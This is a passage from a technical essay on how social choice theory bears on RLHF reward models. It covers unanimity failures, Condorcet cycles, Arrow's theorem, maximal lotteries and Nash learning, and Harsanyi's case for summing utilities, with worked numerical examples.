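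The guarantee also assumes that raters split almost evenly between almost identical responses, as they would if small differences in text led to small differences in reward and raters chose with some randomness. The clumsy rewording breaks this assumption. If everyone notices the clumsier wording and picks the other version, the result is 100-0 however slight their preference, because forced choices don't record its strength. If A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, B's weighted score is 0.575 and A's is 0.55 (counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie), so B still wins.

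Developers who use this method no longer need to hunt for duplicates, but they must decide which responses count as similar. Halpern and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding (the list of numbers that represents a text), distance measure and boundaries of the space. These choices matter on moral questions, where opposite answers can share almost all their words. An embedding that placed "a doctor may help" close to "a doctor may not help" would make the two answers share one weight. The method also gives equal importance to equal volumes of the space, including regions where no sensible response lies.

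### A reward can reverse a unanimous preference

So far each response has had its own freely chosen reward. Under that assumption the fit respects unanimity, meaning that if every rater prefers $y$ to $z$, then $y$ gets the higher reward. Anyone who prefers $z$ to some third response also prefers $y$ to it, so $y$ does at least as well as $z$ against every other response. It also beats $z$ head to head, so its Borda score is higher.

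A real reward model computes every reward from the same parameters. In the simplest version, a frozen language model turns a response into a list of features $\phi(y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(y) = \langle\theta, \phi(y)\rangle$. Training adjusts only $\theta$. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) assumed that each rater's ranking also comes from a weighted sum of these features, and named the resulting problem linear social choice. They proved that the fitted reward can still rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This holds for the logistic loss and essentially every other convex loss in use.

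*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* explains the mechanism with a single rater. In a numerical version of this explanation, each response has two features, detail and tact, and the rater's score is tact plus half of detail.

| Response | Detail | Tact | Rater's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

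The only rater prefers X to Z and Z to Y. The weights that minimize the logistic loss, with the vector $\theta$ limited to length 1, are about 0.998 for detail and 0.055 for tact. These weights rank Z below Y, although the rater prefers Z.

The limit on length means that putting more weight on detail leaves less for tact. Two of the three comparisons involve X, and both depend almost entirely on a large difference in detail, so putting weight on detail lowers the loss a great deal. Y and Z are so close together that no weights within the limit could separate them by much. Ranking them correctly would require more weight on tact than on detail, which would raise the loss on the other two comparisons by more than it reduced the loss on this one.

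Without a limit, a lone rater poses no problem, because the developer can multiply the rater's weights by a large number and fit every comparison almost perfectly. Disagreement among raters also limits how far apart the rewards can be. If some raters prefer X to Y and others prefer Y to X, a large gap between the two rewards leads to confidently wrong predictions for one group, which the logistic loss penalizes heavily. For this reason, Ge and colleagues' original example needs no explicit limit. It has two groups and six responses, in three close pairs, and the groups disagree about every comparison except one. The disputed comparisons dominate the fit, and the fitted reward gets the agreed one wrong.

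*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that unanimity can also fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. The paper conjectures that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture of current language models. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often unanimity fails on ordinary datasets. The worst cases also need more responses as the model grows. The construction for polynomials of degree $d$ uses $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

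Violating unanimity matters more when the voters are a handful of written principles, as in Constitutional AI, than when they are hundreds of raters, who rarely all agree. With principles as voters, a violation means that a response can earn a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less toxic.

In theory, better data can ensure unanimity. With linear rewards, unanimity holds if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly and the two responses in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Even coverage without equal distances isn't enough. Developers can equalise the distances by rescaling, but they may need to reweight comparisons or collect new ones to get even coverage. The fitted reward can still contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. The authors doubt that this is a flaw, since a rule that always follows the majority must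 switch from one group's view to the other's when support passes 50%, and many developers would prefer something in between.

### Ge and colleagues' repaired rule

Ge and colleagues showed that fitting the linear reward to majority verdicts, as in the Copeland rule, restores agreement with majorities whenever a linear reward can match them all. They also proved that neither this method nor any other that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee unanimity when the reward must be linear, because such methods treat a 51% majority the same as a 100% one.

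Their alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, treats unanimous preferences as constraints ("Pareto optimality" is the economists' term for unanimity). It proceeds in steps:

1. Rank the responses by the number of majority contests they win.
2. Go down that list and put in first place the earliest response that some linear reward can place first without reversing any unanimous preference.
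3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way, then third, until every response has a place.

When every rater prefers one response to another, the resulting reward ranks the preferred response higher. The reward matches the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can produce it. A response that more than half the raters put first also ranks first, and raising the winning response on a rater's ballot never makes it lose.

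Applying the rule requires the majority direction for every pair and a list of which preferences are unanimous, and a developer would have to estimate both from samples. A single careless label can make a unanimous preference look contested. The rule also relies on the assumption that each rater's ranking fits the features. If no linear reward respects every unanimous preference, the rule can't even fill first place in the ranking. Ge and colleagues present it as a way to understand and compare methods, not as an attempt to outperform existing ones.

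### How much must a linear reward bend?

Real raters' preferences may not be a linear function of the features the reward model uses. Suppose the only feature measures how far a response supports assisted dying, scoring 0 for a response against it, 1 for a balanced one and 2 for one in favour. A linear reward either rises or falls along this scale, so it cannot rank the balanced response first, even if every rater does.

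Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far a reward must depart from linearity to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate correction, or slack, to the reward for each response $c$, so that $r(c) = \langle\theta, \phi(c)\rangle + \varepsilon_c$. In the example, with a weight of 1, adding 1.001 to the balanced response makes it rank first. They look for the smallest total slack, $\sum_c |\varepsilon_c|$, that puts the preferred response ahead by at least $\eta$ in every unanimous comparison and every majority comparison. If the majorities contradict one another, the method drops some of them but never a unanimous preference. A solution always exists, and a linear program finds it.

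For $m$ responses, the total slack never needs to exceed about $\eta m^2/4$, and Nasipuri and colleagues constructed cases that need at least half of that. The upper bound holds because, even with every weight at zero, slack alone can produce any ranking by spacing the responses $\eta$ apart. A small total may therefore result from a small margin and be only weak evidence that the features fit well.

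Slack also has a practical drawback. It is specific to individual responses, and responses that nobody has judged have none, so the developer can deploy only the linear part, which may still break the axioms. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore proposed a second program that adds a penalty for each comparison the linear part gets wrong. A parameter sets the size of this penalty, and raising it generally leaves fewer errors in the deployed reward but more slack in the judged responses.

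The tests of both programs used data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements for people who disagree. Each test used 500 questions, and each question had five people's rankings of four statements.

| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Bradley-Terry fit | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Least total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
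| Slack plus a charge for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The standard fit reversed unanimous preferences on real rankings, though only about one in 45. Most of its errors were against majorities, which is less surprising because it aims to match shares, while the other two methods aim to match majorities. Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same comparisons they used for fitting. With 768 features and 2,000 statements, a method that focuses on the order of those statements can easily get it right, so we can't tell from these figures which reward would rank new statements better.

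The average total slack was about 0.002. With the margin they used, slack alone would have needed to total at most 0.02, so the features made roughly nine tenths of that slack unnecessary.

### What happens when the features can't tell responses apart?

Features limit which rankings are possible, and they also determine what counts as a separate response. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the error of a reward model into two parts. Let $p$ be the true share for a pair of responses, and let $\tilde p$ be the average share over all pairs that look the same to the model. Then the loss above the lowest achievable level is exactly

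$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the two rewards. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from forcing the remaining shares into a single reward.

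The three responses about assisted dying show both parts. If the features separate all three, there is no embedding loss, and the agreement cost averages 0.11 per comparison. If the features don't distinguish B from C, those two must have the same reward. A reward of 0.41 for A and 0 for the others then matches both of A's 60-40 results exactly, so the agreement cost disappears. But the rewards no longer reflect the unanimous preference for B over C, and the embedding loss averages 0.23. The winner also changes from B to A, because B no longer gains points from beating C. An engineer's choice of embedding may therefore determine whether the model argues for a position or sets out both sides.

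Dong and colleagues argue that richer features reduce the embedding loss but expose more conflicts, so a medium-sized representation is often best. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot replies, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The theory gives this less support than it seems to. If richer features keep all the information in the coarser ones, and the reward can be any function of them, the richer model can always reproduce the coarser model's rewards, so its best fit can't be worse. Their lower bound avoids this by covering only rewards whose gaps never exceed what the shares for each pair imply. The ordinary fit in the example breaks that condition, since it puts A 1.24 above C when their 60-40 split implies only 0.41. The minimum in the experiments is probably partly due to restrictions on the reward or to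 imperfect fitting.

Their point about lost agreement holds however rich the features are. Suppose two thirds of raters prefer a first response to a second, two thirds prefer the second to a third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Matching each result requires a reward gap of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so the three gaps around the circle would have to add up to 2.08, but the gaps between three numbers taken around a circle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward and so predicts an even split in every comparison, when raters actually split two to one.

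## What if majority preferences run in a circle?

So far a majority has preferred A (yes, with reasons) to both B (both sides, no verdict) and C (a refusal). Suppose a third group of raters thinks a chatbot should decline to answer the question, but should take a side if it does answer. They rank C over A over B and make up 25% of raters. Another 40% rank A over B over C, and the remaining 35% rank B over C over A.

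| Comparison | Who prefers the first response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | Groups 1 and 3 | A wins 65-35 |
| B against C | Groups 1 and 2 | B wins 75-25 |
| C against A | Groups 2 and 3 | C wins 60-40 |

Each rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a circle. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Every comparison here sets two groups against the third, so the cycle lasts as long as each group has less than half of the raters. There is no Condorcet winner, so whichever response a developer picks, a majority would prefer a specific alternative.

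Rewards can't form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, when there are no ties, rewards can agree with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. With a cycle of three, any ranking reverses at least one majority. Ranking A over B over C would reverse only the narrowest, the 60-40 result. The standard fit reverses two of the three, because the Borda scores are 0.55 for B, 0.525 for A and 0.425 for C, so the fitted reward ranks B over A over C.

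Sampling the responses in different proportions can put A or C first instead. If refusals (C) make up 10% of the responses in the data and A and B share the rest equally, A comes first. If A makes up 80% and B and C make up 10% each, C comes first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point with a similar cycle.

### What Arrow's theorem assumes

Arrow's theorem extends the problem from majority voting to every other way of combining rankings. Each premise has a counterpart in reward modelling.

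| Premise | What it means for a reward model |
|---|---|
| There are at least three alternatives | A prompt has endless possible responses |
| Raters supply rankings and nothing else | The data show which response a rater prefers, not by how much |
| Any profile can occur | Training must produce a reward whatever the raters think |
| The collective order is complete and has no cycles | Automatic, since numbers always have an order |
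| Unanimity | If every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Judgments about C can't affect whether A's reward exceeds B's |
| No dictator | No single rater's preferences always fix the order of the rewards |

No rule satisfies all of these conditions. Treat a ranking as the answers to three questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? A consistent person can't answer yes to all three, or no to all three. Independence requires the rule to settle each question using only the raters' answers to that question, so the collective answers can all be yes, as they are under majority voting here. Arrow showed that every other question-by-question rule that respects unanimity also gives inconsistent answers for some set of rankings, unless it copies one rater's answers. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem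 as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) develops this view of the theorem and extends it to raters who are indifferent between some alternatives.

Choosing only the best response, instead of ranking them all, doesn't avoid the problem. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick a single winner or a set of acceptable responses.

### Which premise should go?

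One option is to have raters score each response from 0 to 1, rather than only rank them, and use the average score as the reward. Suppose groups 1, 2 and 3 make up 40%, 35% and 25% of raters. Group 1 scores A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. Group 2 scores B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. Group 3 scores C at 1, A at 0.6 and B at 0. B wins with an average of 0.71, ahead of A with 0.55. If group 1 scores B at only 0.1, B falls to 0.39 and A wins, although nobody's ranking has changed. The order of A and B depends only on the scores for A and B, so independence of irrelevant alternatives holds.

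But this holds only if a response's score doesn't depend on which other responses are shown. A rater who always gives 1 to the best response on the screen and 0 to the worst may rescore A and B when C appears. Scores must also mean the same thing for different people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. Choosing a policy then means maximising total welfare, and a planner can limit how much any individual or group may lose.

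A second option is to assume that some profiles never occur. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle if the alternatives lie along a line and each voter prefers whatever is closer to their own favourite point. Among any three alternatives on the line, no voter puts the middle one last. The original two groups fit this pattern, with B in the middle. The third group breaks it because each response is now some group's last choice, so none can be in the middle. A developer can check whether raters fit the pattern but can't make them fit. The Bradley-Terry model is also a restriction of this kind, since shares that follow its formula never form a cycle.

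Standard reward training takes a third option and gives up independence. This has some merit. Group 2 places C between B and A, which is a hint that these raters see a large gap between B and A, and a Borda count uses that hint. But the mix of third responses in RLHF data depends on sampling, not on how strongly raters prefer one response to another.

The last option is to stop requiring a fixed ranking of responses. A language model already produces a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, so a developer can choose that distribution directly.

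### Does the theorem make aggregation impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Arrow's theorem and a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to RLHF and drew a much stronger conclusion, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

Arrow's theorem doesn't support this, because it rules out only one combination of properties, and many rules that treat all raters equally remain. Borda and ranked pairs, for example, have no dictator and fail only independence. Mishra shows how voting rules disagree using a profile that is a cycle, with groups of 30%, 45% and 25%. Counting first places picks the favourite of the 45%, while instant-runoff voting picks the favourite of the 30%. Because the choice of rule can change the winner, there is good reason to follow Mishra's recommendation that developers publish their voting rule, even without an impossibility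 theorem.

Sen proved that if at least two people each have the right to decide a private matter, such as the colour of their own walls, their rights can conflict with unanimous preferences. In Mishra's illustration, two raters rank three statements about a political party: it is fascist, not fascist, or too complicated to classify. The first rater ranks "complicated" over "fascist" over "not fascist". The second ranks "not fascist" over "complicated" over "fascist". Mishra lets the second rater decide two pairs, "fascist" versus "complicated" and "not fascist" versus "complicated".

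These choices are consistent, contrary to what Mishra says. They reproduce the second rater's ranking, which contradicts no preference that the two raters share. Sen's conflict requires each rater to have a choice of their own to decide, and in any case a party's ideology isn't private in the way the colour of someone's walls is. When an answer concerns only the user who asked, a developer can give different users different answers, and Mishra recommends models aligned with particular groups.

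Not every decision needs every axiom, as Dai and Fleisig point out, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that classical results of this type concern the worst case and ignore how real preferences are distributed. A rule that fails on some conceivable profile may work on almost every profile that raters actually have. Still, the theorem means that a developer can't defend a reward model by saying it merely reflects what raters collectively want, because no ranking does so when majority preferences form a cycle.

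### Choosing by lottery

Let $M(y,z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution $p$ over responses that at least ties, on average, with every response $z$:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,M(y,z) \;\ge\; 0.$$

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applies maximal lotteries to ranking AI agents and traces them to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. A maximal lottery is also the solution of a game like rock-paper-scissors, in which two players each name a response and the player whose response gets more votes scores the margin of victory.

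In the cycle, A leads B by 0.30, B leads C by 0.50 and C leads A by 0.20. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the lottery gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.3.

| Opponent | When the lottery draws A | When it draws B | When it draws C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.06 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0 |
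| B | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0 | 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The lottery ties with each response, and therefore with any mixture of them. B has the highest Borda score but the lowest probability, because B beats C so heavily that a little of it is enough to offset A's losses to C. Nor do the probabilities match the sizes of the groups, since 35% of raters rank B first. (Developers who want that match need a different method, such as the one in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025).)

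If the model draws lots, a user who asks twice about assisted dying may get a verdict the first time and a refusal the second. Drawing lots also treats the answers as tied, but once the model has given A, 60% of raters would rather it had given C. A fixed choice also leaves most raters preferring another answer, but at least the model gives the same answer each time.

### Training the lottery by self-play

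A developer can't list every possible response and solve for the probabilities. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, found a way to train towards them. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first. Because it gives neither response a score of its own, a preference model can represent a cycle. The goal is the policy

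$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a random rater prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. When both players use this policy, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the solution is the maximal lottery. The proof covers forced choices too, provided that raters who are indifferent pick at random.

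The current policy writes one response and an opponent writes another. The preference model estimates the chance that a rater prefers the first, and training makes that response more likely if the estimate is above one half and less likely if it is below. So a response still gets a numerical score, but the score depends on the opponent.

In pure self-play the opponent is the current policy, and training may go in circles. When A is common, C does well. As C spreads, B becomes attractive, and then A returns. Munos and colleagues therefore used an opponent part-way between the current policy and the reference model. They proved that, in a simplified setting, the latest policy then settles at the equilibrium, so training doesn't require storing and averaging earlier versions. A single parameter sets the mixture. One extreme is self-play, and the other, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models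 through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, is a fixed opponent.

As in RLHF, a penalty holds the policy near the reference model. The regularised game uses

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}.$$

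This has the same form as the RLHF solution, except that a response's chance of beating the policy itself takes the place of its reward.

If the reference model gives A, B and C equally often, a weak penalty of $\tau = 0.01$ produces a mix of 51% A, 21% B and 28% C, close to the lottery. With $\tau = 0.1$ the mix is 44%, 32% and 24%. With $\tau = 1$ it is nearly even, with B slightly ahead. The effect of a penalty this strong is to score each response by its average result against the reference model's responses, which is in effect a Borda count again. Under a weak penalty, the two methods give very different results. Standard RLHF with $\beta = 0.01$ would make B about 800 times as likely as A.

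### What the lottery fixes, and what it doesn't

When a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always chooses it. If an exact copy of a response is added, the two copies share the original's probability and the other responses keep theirs. Adding a response that the lottery already beats or ties with also leaves the lottery unchanged. In the earlier example where a clumsy rewording of B lifted B above A, the lottery would still choose A.

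*Jackpot!* tested these properties on a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, using 2,048 artificial comparisons between colours. The model trained with self-play almost always chose the majority's favourite, whether or not a third colour was in the data, while the model trained with RLHF gave a different answer when the third colour was added. When the preferences formed a perfectly balanced cycle, the self-play model chose each colour about a third of the time, and the RLHF model always chose green, although the data gave no reason to prefer it. The experiment shows that self-play training can reach the lottery when there are three one-word answers.

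*Jackpot!* also cites a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt as showing that only maximal lotteries satisfy Arrow's main conditions when the outcome can be random. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because Brandl and Brandt allow collective preferences to contain cycles. Halpern and colleagues report that, among rules that use only anonymous comparisons, maximal lotteries have essentially the best worst-case guarantee for total welfare.

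The lottery protects minorities much less than one might expect from its randomness. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, without ties, it mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, a response that beats three others with 53%, 52% and 51% support gets all the probability, even though the other three form a cycle. With just two responses, a 51-49 split gives the larger group everything. Nash learning therefore preserves minority preferences only where majorities conflict, although they present it as a way to preserve those preferences. In the original example, the 40% who rank A last would get A every time.

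The penalty softens this somewhat. With $\tau = 0.01$ and a reference model that favors neither response, the trained model gives the majority's response 73% of the time when the split is 51-49, but still more than 99.99% of the time when it is 60-40.

Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change the lottery's result, however similar the two are. Suppose A beats B by 50.1 to 49.9, so the lottery always picks A. Someone then adds a slightly better wording of B, which beats A by the same margin and also beats the old wording. The new version is now the Condorcet winner, and A's probability drops from 1 to 0. The two versions of B would have nearly the same Borda scores. The lottery is safest against near-copies when one underlying answer beats the other by a clear margin.

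### How common are cycles?

If cycles are rare, most of these methods only pick the majority's favourite. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated rankings of three responses and found that about 6% of the ways of dividing raters among the six possible rankings produced a cycle. They also proved that the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings independently from the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and responses with larger weights tend to rank higher.

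The theorem is limited evidence about human values because it holds the number of raters fixed while the number of responses grows. In the model's population, the share of people who prefer one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, which allows no cycles. The cycles therefore come from sampling only a few raters. If the weights are unequal, cycles in any fixed set of responses would disappear as more raters joined.

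Real rankings produce fewer majority cycles than random ones. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers rank four AI-generated designs per prompt on nine criteria, such as typography and colour. They compared the results with samples of the same size from older datasets.

| Rankings of four items by five people | Share with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Random rankings | 21.1% |
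| Films | 14.6% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| AI-generated images, photographic style | 6.0% |
| Graphic designs, depending on the criterion | 6.2% to 15.0% |

For five of the nine design criteria, the cycle rate wasn't reliably below chance. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the designers share a weak common order and do not form factions with incompatible tastes. The claim about factions doesn't follow, because factions needn't produce cycles. If 60% of raters hold one ranking and 40% hold its exact reverse, the majority preferences match the larger group's ranking and contain no cycle. A low cycle rate is therefore compatible with deep moral conflict. With only five people, some of the cycles could also be accidents of who took part.

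Cycles are much easier to find when the voters are criteria instead of people. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output as voters ranking language models, and reports cycles in 51 of 57 exam subjects. But a subject counted if any three of the six measures produced even one cycle among any three models.

Other datasets contain cycles because researchers put them there. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both use responses rated separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and vary which quality decides each comparison. A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. Tests on such data show whether a preference model can learn a cycle, but they don't measure how often raters produce one.

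### Does Nash learning give better results?

The evidence from language models is thin. Munos and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and had PaLM 2, a large Google model, compare the summaries. Six of the policies trained against different mixtures of opponent. The best of these beat the RLHF policy in 60% of comparisons, and the other five won between 28% and 56%. A policy trained by pure self-play won 49%, and one trained against a fixed opponent won 15%.

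Munos and colleagues say that the experiment was not meant to show that either method is superior, since the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality. The experiment also couldn't show whether Nash learning handles conflicting values better, because summarising Reddit posts rarely raises deep moral disagreements and a single model made all the final judgments.

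## What would justify adding people's values together?

Averaging raters' scores offers a way around Arrow's theorem because ranking options by their total scores can't produce a cycle, as majority preferences can. But a developer could also multiply the scores, or consider only the person who fares worst. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding.

### Harsanyi's theorem

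Harsanyi considered choices between prospects, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A policy that gives response A half the time and response B half the time is a prospect. The theorem has three premises:

- Individual rationality: each person's preferences between prospects obey the axioms of expected utility. The person can compare any two prospects, never prefers in a circle, doesn't reverse a preference because of a tiny enough change in probabilities, and doesn't change their mind about two prospects when someone mixes the same other prospect into both.
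- Social rationality: the preferences that guide the collective decision obey the same axioms.
- Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two prospects, the collective preferences are indifferent too.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already worked out what the axioms imply for one person. Someone who obeys them ranks prospects by their average utility, a number that can be measured from their choices between gambles. Suppose a rater's utility is 1 for A and 0 for C. If the rater is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, B's utility is 0.8. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

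Harsanyi proved that the social value $W$ of any prospect $y$ must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$W(y) = c + \sum_i w_i\,u_i(y).$$

If each person's utility is the same for two prospects, the prospects have the same social value by Pareto indifference, so $W$ depends only on the list of utilities. If a coin flip decides between two prospects, each person's utility for the flip is the average of their utilities for the two prospects. The social value of the flip is likewise the average of the two social values, by social rationality. The same holds for other odds, with the averages weighted by the probabilities, and only a weighted sum of utilities plus a constant behaves this way. If the collective preferences also favour any prospect that someone prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

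Multiplying people's utilities, unlike adding them, can favour one option over another when everyone is indifferent between the two. Suppose one response gives two people utilities of 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and a compromise gives each of them 0.5. Both people are indifferent between the compromise and a coin flip between the other two responses. But the product is 0.25 for the compromise and 0 for each of the other responses, so the average product for the coin flip is also 0. A developer who maximised the average product would therefore always choose the compromise over the coin flip.

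The conclusion is surprising and has force because none of the premises mentions addition. RLHF already builds in social rationality, since it trains the policy to maximise average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A developer who uses RLHF and accepts the other two premises is therefore committed to a weighted sum. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* cites the theorem as its reason for considering only weighted sums.

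### Is a fair lottery better than an unfair certainty?

In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to social rationality, the assumption that social preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose two patients have equal need of a single dose of a drug. If we add their values together, tossing a coin for the dose is exactly as good as giving it to either patient outright. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both patients a chance. That preference violates the axioms, which imply that a lottery between two equally good options can't be better than either option.

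The philosopher John Broome replies by counting unfairness as part of the outcome. A patient who loses a fair toss then has a different outcome from one who never had a chance, and a sum can value the two differently. This saves the axioms, but it doesn't help a reward model, which scores the text of a response without information about how the policy chose it.

Diamond's point matters more for a language model than for allocating a single dose, because the model answers the same kind of question many times. Suppose half the users want a verdict on assisted dying, half want to hear both sides, and the stakes are equal. A policy that alternates between the two kinds of answer gives everyone what they want half the time, but its total value is no higher than that of a policy that always satisfies the same half.

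### Do these utilities measure welfare?

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but doubted that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare. Harsanyi's utility describes how a person gambles, and a cautious person's utility may rise more slowly than their welfare. Suppose utility is the square root of welfare. An unequal policy gives two people welfare of 100 and 0, while an equal policy gives each 36. The unequal policy has more total welfare (100 against 72), but the equal one has more total utility (12 against 10). Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take for something show how much it matters to them. That is often true, but the risks they take can also depend on how much they fear risk itself, and the theorem doesn't separate the two.

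Reward models are even further from the setting of Harsanyi's theorem, because nobody asks raters to choose between gambles. A Bradley-Terry reward reflects how consistently people choose one response over another, which may not track their attitude to gambles or their welfare. The theorem therefore does not by itself justify adding these rewards across raters.

The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Two raters may both want a chatbot to describe the law on assisted dying, one because they expect the information to deter patients and the other because they expect it to help them. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that when people differ in both beliefs and values, the theorem's premises usually conflict unless one person's preferences determine the group's.

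### Where do the weights come from?

Harsanyi's theorem shows that weights exist but not how large they are. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing that person's weight by ten leaves every social value unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until everyone's utilities are measured in the same unit.

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He thought an impartial person should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected, and would then maximise average utility. But that person must compare being a dying patient whose request is refused with being a curious student who gets an unwanted lecture. Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle such comparisons. Harsanyi answered that people make them every day by imagining themselves in someone else's position. People do this, but those with different values may imagine the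 same position differently.

Developers often avoid the question by putting everyone on the same scale, say from 0 for a rater's least favourite response to 1 for their favourite. This treats everyone as having the same stake in every prompt, whether it is about their own death or a homework exercise.

The choice of scale can determine the winner. Suppose raters value three possible answers to a yes-or-no question. Answer A says yes and gives reasons, B presents both sides without a verdict, and C is a refusal. Group 1, with 60% of raters, values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0. Group 2, with the other 40%, values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average is 0.60 for A and 0.46 for B, so A wins. If the question matters twice as much to group 2, its values should run from 0 to 2. B's average is then 0.86, and B wins.

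### Sum, product or minimum?

A rule that combines individual utilities into one measure is a social welfare function. Besides the sum, the two most common are the product, which economists call Nash welfare, and the minimum, which they associate with the philosopher John Rawls. With both groups on a scale from 0 to 1, these are the results for the same example:

| Rule | A | B | Winner | What raters' scales must share |
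|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (as an average) | 0.60 | 0.46 | A | A unit |
| Product (as a geometric mean) | 0 | 0.25 | B | Nothing, but each needs a meaningful zero |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.10 | B | Comparable levels |

The product doesn't require a common unit. Doubling group 2's values multiplies every response's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. However, the ranking does depend on where zero is. Adding 1 to everyone's values gives A a geometric mean of 1.52 and B a geometric mean of 1.40, so A wins.

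This is a serious problem in RLHF, where fitted rewards have no natural zero. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses this problem to argue for summing. Under mild conditions, a method of combining individual rewards must be a weighted sum plus a constant if it is to give the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with people's choices. The argument does not require gambles or social rationality, but it does not determine the weights.

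Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum. They first estimate a reward $r_i$ for each of $N$ raters and then combine the rewards as

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

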